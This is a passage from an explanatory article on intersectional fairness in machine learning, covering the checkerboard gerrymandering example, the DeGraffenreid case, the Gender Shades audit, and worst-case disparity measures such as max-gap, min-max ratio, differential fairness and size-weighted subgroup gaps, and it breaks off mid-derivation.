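# Intersectional fairness as the largest disparity across subgroups: definition, and behaviour as protected attributes are added

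## Protected attributes, group rates and what single-attribute checks can miss

Intersectional fairness is a part of algorithmic fairness that concerns people who belong to several socially significant groups at once. Black women, for example, may fare worse under a decision system than separate figures for women and for Black people would suggest. A common way to measure the problem is to form a group for every combination of characteristics, calculate how far each group's treatment departs from a reference value, and report the largest departure.

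### Classifiers and their rates

A binary classifier is a rule that takes in information about a person and returns one of two answers, such as lend or refuse. One answer, usually the one people want, is called positive, and a person who receives it is "selected". Many classifiers are built to predict a true outcome, called the label, such as whether the applicant would repay. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, for which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern.

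Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe each person by a list of protected attributes, a list of other features and a label. Their auditor sees the protected attributes, the labels and the classifier's decisions, but need not know that the other features exist. Those features might be consumer data that a credit-scoring company has bought and keeps private. Auditing here means counting decisions for each group, without inspecting the model.

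Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness", which forbids the classifier to use protected attributes, because other features often encode those attributes. A postcode, for example, can reveal a good deal about race. Checking for unfairness therefore still requires counting results by group, and most checks use three rates.

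Suppose 100 women apply for a loan. Sixty would repay and 40 would default. The lender approves 45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40. The selection rate is the share approved among all the women, 55%. The true positive rate is the share approved among women who would repay, 45 out of 60 or 75%. The false positive rate is the share approved among women who would default, 10 out of 40 or 25%. If $D$ is the decision (1 for approval), $Y$ is the label (1 for an applicant who would repay) and $g$ is the group, these rates are $P(D=1 \mid g)$, $P(D=1 \mid Y=1, g)$ and $P(D=1 \mid Y=0, g)$.

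Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. It is easy to check because it needs no labels, but Hardt and colleagues raise two objections. First, a lender can satisfy it while choosing carefully among men and more or less at random among women, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. They point out that this can happen without ill intent when the lender has little data on one group. Second, if the groups differ in how often they repay, statistical parity rules out even a perfect predictor. If 80 of 100 male applicants and 60 of 100 female applicants would repay, a lender who foresaw every default would approve 80% of men and 60% of women, which violates statistical parity.

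Their alternative, equal opportunity, requires equal true positive rates, meaning that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The lender with perfect foresight meets this requirement because its true positive rate is 100% for both sexes. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. Checking equal opportunity requires the label, in this case whether each applicant would repay, and a lender never learns this about the people it turned away.

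"Equal opportunity" originally meant equal true positive rates, and it has that meaning below. Kearns and colleagues use the term for equal false positive rates, which is a different requirement. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology" across the field, and this is an example.

### Marginal groups, cells and the checkerboard

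A marginal group contains everyone who shares one value of one protected attribute, such as all women or all white people. A cell contains everyone who shares the same value of every attribute under study. In a study of sex and race, Black women form a cell. Adding age splits that cell into narrower ones, such as Black women aged 40 to 59. A subgroup is any group defined by a value of at least one attribute, which includes marginal groups, cells and groups that fix more than one attribute but not all. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) makes similar distinctions, using "independent" for marginal groups, "intersectional" for combinations and "gerrymandering" for all of them together.

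The word gerrymandering echoes a thought experiment by Kearns and colleagues. Take a population split evenly by sex and, independently, by race, so that Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter. A classifier selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. Its selection rates look like this:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 100% | 0% | 50% |
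| **White** | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| **Both races** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The four entries in the middle are the cells. The right-hand and bottom edges show the marginal groups, and the corner shows the whole population. The rate is 50% for both men and women, and 50% for both Black people and white people, so an auditor who checks either attribute alone finds perfect statistical parity, even though the rate is 0% for Black women and white men.

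Checking equal opportunity one attribute at a time also misses this disparity. Suppose half the people in each subgroup are qualified. The classifier selects every qualified Black man and no qualified Black woman, yet the true positive rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people.

The marginal checks can pass even when selection rates differ widely between subgroups. Let $r_{BM}$, $r_{BW}$, $r_{WM}$ and $r_{WW}$ be the selection rates of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. With cells of equal size, parity between the sexes means $r_{BM} + r_{WM} = r_{BW} + r_{WW}$, and parity between the races means $r_{BM} + r_{BW} = r_{WM} + r_{WW}$. Adding the two equations gives $r_{BM} = r_{WW}$, and subtracting them gives $r_{BW} = r_{WM}$. These equations do not limit the difference between $r_{BM}$ and $r_{BW}$. If the classifier selects half of everyone, Black men and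 white women can have a rate of $50 + t$ per cent and the other two cells $50 - t$, for any $t$ from 0 to 50, and both checks will pass. The example above is the extreme case, but the checks also miss a 60–40 pattern.

If every cell has the same selection rate, every marginal group has that rate too, because a marginal group's rate is the average of its cells' rates, weighted by cell size. (For true positive rates, the weights are the numbers of qualified people.) Checking the cells therefore covers the marginal groups, at least for exact equality, but checking the marginal groups does not cover the cells.

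A perfect checkerboard is contrived because it requires the disadvantage of being Black to reverse completely between men and women. Kearns and colleagues argue that the problem is not just hypothetical, and report similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real datasets. Partial masking, where the marginal figures show a disparity but misstate its size or location, does not require a complete reversal.

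### Black women at General Motors

The concern comes from employment law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that American antidiscrimination law worked along a "single axis", considering one attribute at a time. Courts pictured race discrimination as happening to Black men and sex discrimination as happening to white women, so Black women fit neither picture.

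Crenshaw's leading example is a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant. The numbers here come from the Eighth Circuit's decision on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women as hourly production workers in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, and by late 1973 it had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 employees. A recession followed, and in January 1974 the company laid people off in reverse order of hiring, back to those who had started in May 1968. Every Black woman except the janitor lost her job. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule perpetuated the earlier exclusion.

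The trial court held that under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, the women could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination "but not a combination of both". General Motors had employed women before 1964, so in the court's view the seniority system had no past sex discrimination to perpetuate. Crenshaw points out that those women were white. On race, the judge recommended joining the claim to another suit already pending against the company. In terms of the table, the court considered the margins but not the cell for Black women. It also reasoned, in a way that anticipates a good deal of later mathematics, that recognising Black women as a class would invite new protected classes governed only by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", and so open Pandora's box.

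Short accounts of the case often stop there, which makes the law look more settled than it was. The Eighth Circuit said that it did not "subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning. It sent part of the case back and upheld part of the judgment on other grounds, because the Supreme Court had meanwhile protected neutral seniority systems even where they preserve the effects of earlier discrimination. Three years later, in *Jefferies*, another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that Title VII does protect Black women as a subgroup, contrary to the trial judge's view (Pappoe, 2019, *The Shortcomings of Title VII for the Black Female Plaintiff*). Crenshaw acknowledges *Jefferies* in a footnote, but takes the fact that courts found such claims unusual as evidence for the argument.

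Another case in the same article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, involved a more practical difficulty, the small size of the subgroup. The courts would not let Moore, a Black woman, represent all the women at the company, so she had to prove her case with statistics on Black women alone. Over the years in question, Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts. The appeals court observed that promoting just two Black women would have brought the number up to the expected level, and found that Moore had not sufficiently shown discriminatory impact. Crenshaw notes that a plaintiff limited to such a small group may never have enough people for a statistically significant result.

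Crenshaw's argument also went beyond counting, to the claim that the combined experience is more than the sum of racism and sexism.

### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the issue concrete in machine learning by testing three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The products were the versions that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling in April and May 2017.

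IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, was 79.6% lighter-skinned, and only 4.4% of the people in it, about 22, were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled a new set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and for contrasting skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They assigned sex from names, titles and appearance. Darker-skinned women, the smallest of the four resulting groups, made up 21.3% of the new set, and lighter-skinned men, the largest, made up 30.3%.

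The error rates, in per cent, were as follows:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| All men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| All lighter-skinned people | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

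Buolamwini and Gebru describe the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, that is, the share of wrong answers among faces given a particular label. Their published figures are better read as the share of faces misclassified in each group, because the rates for darker women and darker men, weighted by subgroup size, average out to the rate for all darker people.

Unlike in the checkerboard example, checking sex alone or skin type alone would have revealed a problem in all three products. But the single-attribute figures were misleading about how bad the problem was and whom it affected. IBM's error rates differed by 14.7 points between women and men and by 19.2 points between darker and lighter faces, but by 34.4 points between darker women and lighter men. The Face++ figures are even more misleading. An 11.8-point gap by skin type suggests that the product performed poorly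 on darker faces generally, but its error rate for darker men was 0.7%, the lowest of its four subgroups.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have contributed to the differences in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had consistent portraits and a wide spread of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else. This is decent evidence that image quality was not the whole explanation, though some of the comparison groups were small, with only about 27 lighter-skinned women among the 437 South African members. Buolamwini and Gebru also did not attribute the errors to skin tone itself, because darker skin may go along with facial geometry or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the companies' training data.

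The 2017 figures are out of date. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the audit and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first one. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named and found the same disparity there. Amazon's product had an error rate of 8.66% overall but 31.37% for darker-skinned women, and the figures for Kairos were 6.60% and 22.50%. Public pressure seems to have improved the products of the companies named in the first audit, but not those of their competitors.

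Later research found similar disparities in face recognition, age estimation and emotion recognition, according to the review of earlier work in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Suitable test data also remains scarce. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a skin-tone classifier on several widely used face datasets and found no significant presence of the darker half of a ten-tone scale in any of them, including FACET and FairFace, which were built for fairness testing. The classifier makes errors, but if its estimates are roughly right, an auditor who splits one of these datasets by skin tone and sex will find very few darker-skinned women.

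## How the largest gap across subgroups is defined

The maximum subgroup disparity is the largest gap, or the most extreme ratio, in rates among the subgroups examined. It gives auditors a single number when there are too many subgroups to compare easily by eye. An auditor can simply list the rates for four subgroups, but two sexes, six ethnic groups and five age bands make 60. Researchers have published several versions of this measure under different names. The versions differ in only a few choices, but using one instead of another can lead to a different conclusion about which of two models is fairer.

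Two imaginary models, A and B, decide on the same 1,000 loan applicants. The figures in brackets are the numbers of people approved.

| | Applicants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 60% (240) | 20% (80) |
| White women | 300 | 50% (150) | 15% (45) |
| Black men | 200 | 50% (100) | 15% (30) |
| Black women | 100 | 30% (30) | 8% (8) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 52% (520) | 16.3% (163) |

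### Four choices

The measure is the largest disparity across subgroups. To calculate it, the auditor has to choose which subgroups to compare, which rate to use, what to compare each subgroup's rate with, and whether to take differences or ratios.

The subgroups are usually the cells. An auditor can add the marginal groups, and any groups in between, but this often leaves the largest gap unchanged. Marginal rates are averages of cell rates, so they cannot be further from a fixed reference than the most extreme cell. Model A approves 45% of women and 43.3% of Black people, and both rates are closer to the overall 52% than the 30% rate for Black women.

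The rate can be, for example, the selection rate, the true positive rate, the false positive rate or the false negative rate (the share of qualified people whom the classifier turns down). The choice of rate determines who is counted. Comparing true positive rates leaves out everyone who would have defaulted, which makes the cells smaller. The examples below use selection rates unless they name another.

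A subgroup's gap is commonly measured against one of four references. Under model A, the approval rate for Black women is 22 percentage points below the population average of 52%. It is 24.4 points below the rate for their complement, the 900 applicants who are not Black women, of whom model A approves 490 (54.4%). The gap from the complement is larger because the population average includes the subgroup's own rate. If the subgroup makes up a share $p$ of the population, its gap from the average is exactly $1-p$ times its gap from everyone else. The gap between Black women and the best-treated cell, white men, is 30 points. An auditor can also compare every cell with every other, and the largest difference is again 30 points, since it is always between the best-treated and worst-treated cells.

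The overall rate depends on the mix of applicants as well as on how the model treats them. If model A's four rates stay the same but 700 of the applicants are Black women and 100 come from each of the other cells, the overall rate falls to 37%. Black women are then only 7 points below the overall rate, and the largest gap is for white men, who are 23 points above it. The largest pairwise difference is still 30 points. An auditor who wants to compare one model's behaviour in two cities with different populations therefore has good reason to prefer pairwise differences.

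Comparing each cell only with its complement can understate a disparity between marginal groups. Suppose a population has four cells of equal size, two of men and two of women, and a classifier selects every man and no woman. The selection rates of men and women differ by 100 percentage points, but no cell's rate differs from its complement's by more than 67. With the complement as the reference, the family of subgroups therefore has to include the marginal groups as well as the cells.

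All of these versions count a gap in full, however small the subgroup. Kearns and colleagues instead multiply each gap by the subgroup's share of the population, so a large gap in a very small subgroup counts for little.

### Max-gap fairness and the min-max ratio

The plainest version that uses differences is max-gap fairness, which Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, set out in a general form that covers many earlier definitions. Let $r_g$ be the rate of cell $g$, and give each cell a weight $w_g$ so that the weights add up to 1. Then

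$$\bar r = \sum_g w_g\, r_g, \qquad \text{max-gap} = \max_g \left| r_g - \bar r \right|.$$

If the weights are population shares, $\bar r$ is the overall selection rate, and the max-gap is 0.22 for model A and 0.083 for model B. The auditor can also choose other weights. With equal weights, model A's reference is 0.475, the average of its four rates, and its max-gap falls to 0.175. The weights are used only to compute the reference, so a small cell's gap counts as much as a large cell's. For an error rate, the reference equals the overall rate if each cell is weighted by its share of the relevant people (for example, those who would repay), which can differ considerably from its share of the population.

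Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, divide instead of subtracting. Their min-max ratio is the lowest cell rate over the highest:

$$\text{min-max ratio} = \frac{\min_g r_g}{\max_g r_g}.$$

A ratio of 1 means every cell has the same rate, and lower values are worse. Model A scores $0.30/0.60 = 0.50$ and model B scores $0.08/0.20 = 0.40$. The formula contains no average, so the mix of applicants does not affect the ratio.

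Ghosh and colleagues tried the ratio on a model that predicts whether law school candidates passed the bar exam. They compared false negative rates, the share of candidates who passed but whom the model wrongly predicted would fail. The rate was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men, a ratio of 0.36. It was 1.0% for white and 2.6% for non-white candidates, a ratio of 0.40. Across the eight subgroups of sex and race, the rate ranged from 0.24% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men, and the ratio dropped to about 0.04. Although women had a lower rate than men overall, the rate for Black women (3.9%) was more than two and a half times the rate for white men (1.5%).

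The same method works for other kinds of output. For a classifier with five possible answers, for instance, Ghosh and colleagues calculate the ratio for each answer and keep the lowest.

### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulation used a ratio of this kind long before machine learning did. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb in guidelines from 1978 (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). If the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate, federal enforcement agencies will generally regard this as "evidence of adverse impact". *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, by Raghavan and Kim, gives the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.74, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

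This is a min-max ratio with a threshold of 0.8, but it is applied to one attribute at a time. The guidelines call for records by sex and by race or ethnic group, and list no combinations of the two. Under model A, the ratio is 0.79 between women and men and 0.78 between Black and white applicants, both just below the threshold, but it is 0.50 among the cells. The checkerboard classifier has a ratio of 1 for each attribute alone and 0 among the cells.

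The 80% threshold does not by itself settle whether a disparity counts as adverse impact. According to the EEOC, a smaller disparity can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere. These provisions matter more for cells than for the larger groups the guidelines were written for. Raghavan and Kim observe that many efforts to build fair models cite the rule as a measure of compliance with discrimination law. Code that only compares a ratio with 0.8 omits these qualifications.

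The rule's official standing is also in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, or liability for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026) argues in the opinion that plaintiffs must show that the employer's practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected that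 the rescission would take effect in January 2027 and would not bind other agencies that use the same text.

### Differential fairness, elift and slift

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, took the four-fifths rule as a starting point. They apply it to cells, replace the fixed threshold with a sliding scale, and cover every outcome, refusals included. A classifier is $\epsilon$-differentially fair if, for each outcome $y$ and each pair of cells $g$ and $h$ that contain anyone,

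$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(D=y \mid g)}{P(D=y \mid h)} \le e^{\epsilon}.$$

The measure is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which this holds. For approvals, the gap is the logarithm of the highest rate among the cells minus the logarithm of the lowest. The gap for refusals is calculated the same way, and $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two. The full definition requires the bound to hold for a set of plausible populations, in case the auditor is unsure which one the applicants come from. An $\epsilon$ of 0 means equal treatment, and an $\epsilon$ of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, means that some outcome is twice as likely in one cell as in another. The four-fifths threshold corresponds to $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.223.

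Under model A, white men are twice as likely as Black women to get a loan (60% against 30%), and Black women are 1.75 times as likely to be refused (70% against 40%). The larger factor is 2, so $\epsilon = \ln 2$. Under model B the factors are 2.5 for approvals and 1.15 for refusals, which gives $\epsilon = \ln 2.5$, about 0.92.

Approvals determine $\epsilon$ in both cases, but refusals determine it when the highest and lowest approval rates add up to more than 100%. In an example from Foulds and colleagues, an imaginary university admits 93.1%, 86.7%, 73.0% and 68.8% of the applicants in four cells of race and gender. The highest admission rate is 1.35 times the lowest, a min-max ratio of 0.74. But the university refuses 31.3% of applicants in the cell with the lowest admission rate and 6.9% in the cell with the highest, a factor of 4.5, so $\epsilon$ is 1.511. Someone who saw only that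 figure might well wrongly conclude that applicants in one cell were more than four times as likely to be admitted as those in another.

Foulds and colleagues cover every outcome for two reasons. First, if people attach any values of zero or more to the possible decisions, no cell's expected value can exceed another's by more than a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. Second, the definition limits what a decision reveals about a person, because it adapts a standard privacy definition called differential privacy. If someone learns that a person got a loan and uses this to guess the person's race and sex, the odds between any two cells can shift by at most the same factor.

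Foulds and colleagues also offer a milder version, which subtracts the $\epsilon$ of the historical data from the $\epsilon$ of the classifier to measure only the disparity that the classifier adds. On a census dataset, an ordinary classifier had an $\epsilon$ of 2.115, which was 0.210 higher than that of the data. They call this the more politically conservative measure because it is not meant to correct inequality already in the data.

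Morina and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, use two ratios for the positive outcome alone. Elift, short for extended lift, is a cell's rate divided by the population's rate. Slift, or selection lift, is one cell's rate divided by another's:

$$\text{elift}(g) = \frac{P(D=1 \mid g)}{P(D=1)}, \qquad \text{slift}(g,h) = \frac{P(D=1 \mid g)}{P(D=1 \mid h)}.$$

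As in differential fairness, $\epsilon$ is the smallest number that keeps every such ratio between $e^{-\epsilon}$ and $e^{\epsilon}$. Under model A, elift is 1.15 for white men and 0.58 for Black women. The second value is further from 1 on a logarithmic scale, so $\epsilon$ is 0.55. The most extreme slift is 2, which gives an $\epsilon$ of 0.69. In a census example from Morina and colleagues, rates of 30% and 6% give a slift of 5.

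Some of these measures overlap. The $\epsilon$ for slift is minus the logarithm of the min-max ratio, so the two always rank models in the same order. For a yes-or-no classifier, it also equals the $\epsilon$ of differential fairness, unless refusals are more unequal than approvals. These measures are still the usual ones. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) tests differential fairness, elift, slift and the size-weighted gap as the field's current metrics.

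Applied to the two lenders, the measures give the following results.

| | Model A | Model B | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap from the population average | 0.22 | 0.083 | B |
| Largest gap from the complement | 0.244 | 0.092 | B |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.30 | 0.12 | B |
| Min-max ratio | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| $\epsilon$ for elift | 0.55 | 0.71 | A |
| $\epsilon$ for slift | 0.69 | 0.92 | A |
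| $\epsilon$ for differential fairness | 0.69 | 0.92 | A |

### Why the two models change places

Model B ranks better on every measure that uses differences, and model A on every measure that uses ratios. The choice of reference changes the numbers quite a bit but doesn't change the ranking here.

Model B approves about a third as many people. Suppose the lender had simply cut all of model A's rates to a third. White men would have a rate of 20% and Black women 10%. The ratio would still be 0.50, but the difference would have shrunk from 30 points to 10, without any change in how the cells fare relative to one another. Model B gives Black women 8% instead of 10%, so in relative terms they do worse than under model A, but the general scarcity of loans more than hides this in the difference. If $\rho$ is the min-max ratio and $r_{\max}$ the highest rate, the two measures are related by

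$$r_{\max} - r_{\min} = r_{\max}\,(1-\rho).$$

The top rate times the relative shortfall is $0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.30$ for model A and $0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.12$ for model B. The product is smaller for model B because its top rate is two-thirds lower, even though its relative shortfall is a fifth higher.

The min-max ratio, unlike the difference, depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. If it counts refusals, the ratio becomes $0.40/0.70 = 0.57$ for model A and $0.80/0.92 = 0.87$ for model B, so model B is now fairer by ratio as well as by difference. This happens because model B refuses nearly everyone, which makes its refusal rates similar in relative terms. Differential fairness removes the need to choose an outcome by always using the more unequal one.

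### Rates near zero, and when to use which form

Ratios behave badly when a rate gets close to zero. Hold white men at model B's rate of 20% and reduce the number of loans to the 100 Black women step by step:

| Black women approved | Difference from white men | Ratio | $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 100 | 12 points | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 4 of 100 | 16 points | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 2 of 100 | 18 points | 0.10 | 2.30 |
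| 1 of 100 | 19 points | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 0 of 100 | 20 points | 0 | infinite |

The last refusal changes the difference by one point but raises $\epsilon$ from 3 to infinity. Once any cell's rate reaches zero, the ratio stays at zero whatever the rates in the other cells. Morina and colleagues assume that every cell's rate is above zero, and Foulds and colleagues offer a smoothed estimate that adds a small constant to the counts.

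The face-analysis error rates in *Gender Shades* show the same thing. Microsoft's product made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so its min-max ratio was 0, the worst possible, and would have been 0 even if its error rate for darker-skinned women had been only 0.1%. Yet its largest difference between subgroups was 20.8 percentage points, the smallest of the three products, compared with 33.8 for Face++ and 34.4 for IBM. The difference seems the more sensible measure for this data.

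The choice between a ratio and a difference is less clear for the bar exam model. Its false negative rate is 0.24% for Asian women and 6.5% for Black men, a ratio of about 0.04. Expressed as true positive rates, the same predictions give 99.8% and 93.5%, a ratio of 0.94, which would easily pass a four-fifths test. The difference is 6.3 points either way. If a wrongly predicted failure is considered a serious harm, it matters that Black men suffered it 27 times as often as Asian women, which the ratio of false negative rates shows. The 6.3-point difference is more useful for deciding how many candidates a correction would help.

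Differences usually suit cases where the harm depends on how many people it reaches, such as missed diagnoses or wrongful refusals. A difference of 6 percentage points means six more people in every hundred, and multiplying it by the size of the cell gives the number of people affected. If Black women received loans at the same rate as white men, 30 more of them would have loans under model A and 12 more under model B.

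Ratios suit scarce goods such as jobs, grants and university places, where limited supply keeps every rate low. If a foundation funds at most 3% of the applicants in any cell, no difference can exceed 3 points, so a model that funded no Black women at all would pass a tolerance of 5 points. Its ratio would be 0, which would make the exclusion clear. When the two forms disagree, as they do for models A and B, the rates themselves are more informative than either, and for most audits a table of rates takes no extra work to print.

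### Taking a maximum instead of an average

An auditor could also average the gaps over the population. For model A this gives 6.4 points, since 40% of applicants are in a cell with a gap of 8 points, 50% are in cells with a gap of 2, and 10% are in a cell with a gap of 22.

The average gap can fall even when the worst-treated cell does worse, because smaller gaps in other cells can offset the change. Suppose a third model, C, approves 55% of applicants in every cell except Black women, of whom it approves 25%. It makes 520 loans, the same as model A, but white men get 20 fewer, white women 15 more, Black men 10 more and Black women 5 fewer. The average gap falls to 5.4 points because three of the four cells, which hold 90% of the applicants, now have the same rate. The largest gap, however, rises from 22 points to 27. Foulds and colleagues make a related objection to total utilitarianism,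 the view that only the sum of welfare counts, because it allows gains for a large group to justify losses for a smaller one.

Ghosh and colleagues appeal to the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. This supports looking at the bottom of the table, but it does not quite support any of the measures above. Rawls's principle concerns how well the worst-off fare, whereas a gap or a ratio concerns how far they are from someone else. A lender can improve model A's ratio by approving fewer white men, which does nothing for Black women. On a strictly Rawlsian reading, model A is better than model B because it gives the worst-treated cell a rate of 30% instead of 8%, and the comparison with white men does not come into it. (This treats the number of loans as something the lender is free to change. If capital is fixed, the two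 models are answers to different problems.)

The main objection to the maximum is that it does not show how many groups have a problem. Suppose there are 12 cells of equal size. One model selects 60% of people in each of 11 cells and 30% in the twelfth. Another selects 60% in each of six cells and 30% in each of the other six. Both have a largest pairwise difference of 30 percentage points and a lowest-to-highest ratio of 0.50, although the low rate applies to a twelfth of the population under the first model and half of it under the second. If a developer raised the rate to 60% in five of the second model's six low cells, neither figure would change until the rate in the sixth also rose.

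Measuring from the population average makes this worse. The model with one low cell has an average of 57.5% and a largest gap of 27.5 points. In the model with six low cells, the additional low rates reduce the average to 45% and the largest gap to 15 points. The second model is therefore much fairer by max-gap fairness, even though it gives the low rate to six times as many people.

Gohar and Cheng note that nearly all existing measures depend on the most disadvantaged group. They describe one exception, probabilistic fairness, which Molina and Loiseau proposed in 2022. It allows the disparity to exceed a tolerance $\epsilon$ for at most a share $\delta$ of the population. In a simple version, with a tolerance of 20 points below the best-treated cell, the disparity exceeds the tolerance for 8% of the population under the model with one low cell and 50% under the model with six. Unlike the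 maximum, probabilistic fairness can allow a model to refuse everyone in a cell if that cell makes up less than $\delta$ of the population. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take a middle course and average the gaps over a chosen share of the groups, those treated worst.

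## Whether a subgroup's gap should count in proportion to its size

An auditor can count every subgroup's gap in full, weight each gap by the subgroup's size, or ignore subgroups below a minimum size. The choice often changes which subgroup ranks worst.

### Population share times gap

Kearns and colleagues proposed the weighted version. Let $p_g$ be the share of the population in subgroup $g$, $r_g$ its selection rate and $\bar r$ the overall selection rate. A classifier satisfies $\gamma$-subgroup fairness if, for every subgroup in the chosen family,

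$$p_g \left| r_g - \bar r \right| \le \gamma.$$

The smallest $\gamma$ for which this holds is the largest size-weighted gap. Under model A, which approves 52% of applicants overall, the cells score as follows.

| | Share of applicants | Gap | Size-weighted gap | Loans compared with a 52% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.4 | +0.08 | 0.032 | 32 more |
| White women | 0.3 | −0.02 | 0.006 | 6 fewer |
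| Black men | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.004 | 4 fewer |
| Black women | 0.1 | −0.22 | 0.022 | 22 fewer |

The last column is the weighted gap multiplied by the 1,000 applicants. It shows how many loans each cell gains or loses relative to equal approval rates across cells. White men receive 32 more loans, and the other three cells together receive 32 fewer.

Black women have the largest unweighted gap, but white men, the group the model favours, have the largest weighted gap because the formula treats gaps above and below the average alike. An auditor could look only at groups below the average, but if the family includes marginal groups, Black women (0.022) still rank behind women as a whole (0.028) and Black people as a whole (0.026). Weighting tends to rank broad groups above narrower ones, though it still detects the gaps in the checkerboard classifier, where each cell scores $0.25 \times 0.5 =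 0.125$ and every marginal group scores 0.

Although $\gamma$ can nominally be anything from 0 to 1, no weighted gap can exceed 0.25, so a tolerance of 0.05 is looser than it sounds. The maximum occurs when one half of the population always gets the favourable outcome and the other half never does. A subgroup whose population share is below $\gamma$ can never breach the limit. With an overall approval rate of 52% and a tolerance of 0.02, a lender could refuse every member of any subgroup that makes up less than 3.8% of applicants without exceeding it. A subgroup with 0.1% of the population and a gap of 0.5 scores only 0.0005, the same as a group with half the population and a gap of 0.1 percentage points.

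Kearns and colleagues also define a version for false positive rates. It weights each subgroup's gap by the share of the whole population that belongs to the subgroup and has a negative label, such as women who would default. If only 10% of applicants would default, no subgroup can score above 0.025, however unequal the false positive rates are. A tolerance that is reasonable for selection rates may therefore be far too generous for false positive rates.

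### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare the make-up of two populations. For two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) is the largest difference in the share that any subgroup holds:

$$\text{MSD}(\mu,\nu) = \max_g \left| \mu(g) - \nu(g) \right|.$$

The family includes marginal groups as well as cells. If the two distributions are a training dataset and a census, MSD measures how badly the data misrepresents some part of the population. To audit a classifier, one can let $\mu$ describe the people it accepts and $\nu$ the people it rejects. White men make up 46.2% of the 520 people model A accepts and 33.3% of the 480 it rejects, a difference of 12.8 points. Black women make up 5.8% and 14.6% of these groups, a difference of 8.8 points. No subgroup has a larger difference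 than white men, so the MSD is 0.128.

The formula has no explicit weight, but size matters all the same, since a group with a tiny share of both populations cannot have a large difference between its shares. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, made the connection exact. A subgroup's share of the accepted people is $p_g r_g/\bar r$, and its share of the rejected people is $p_g(1-r_g)/(1-\bar r)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

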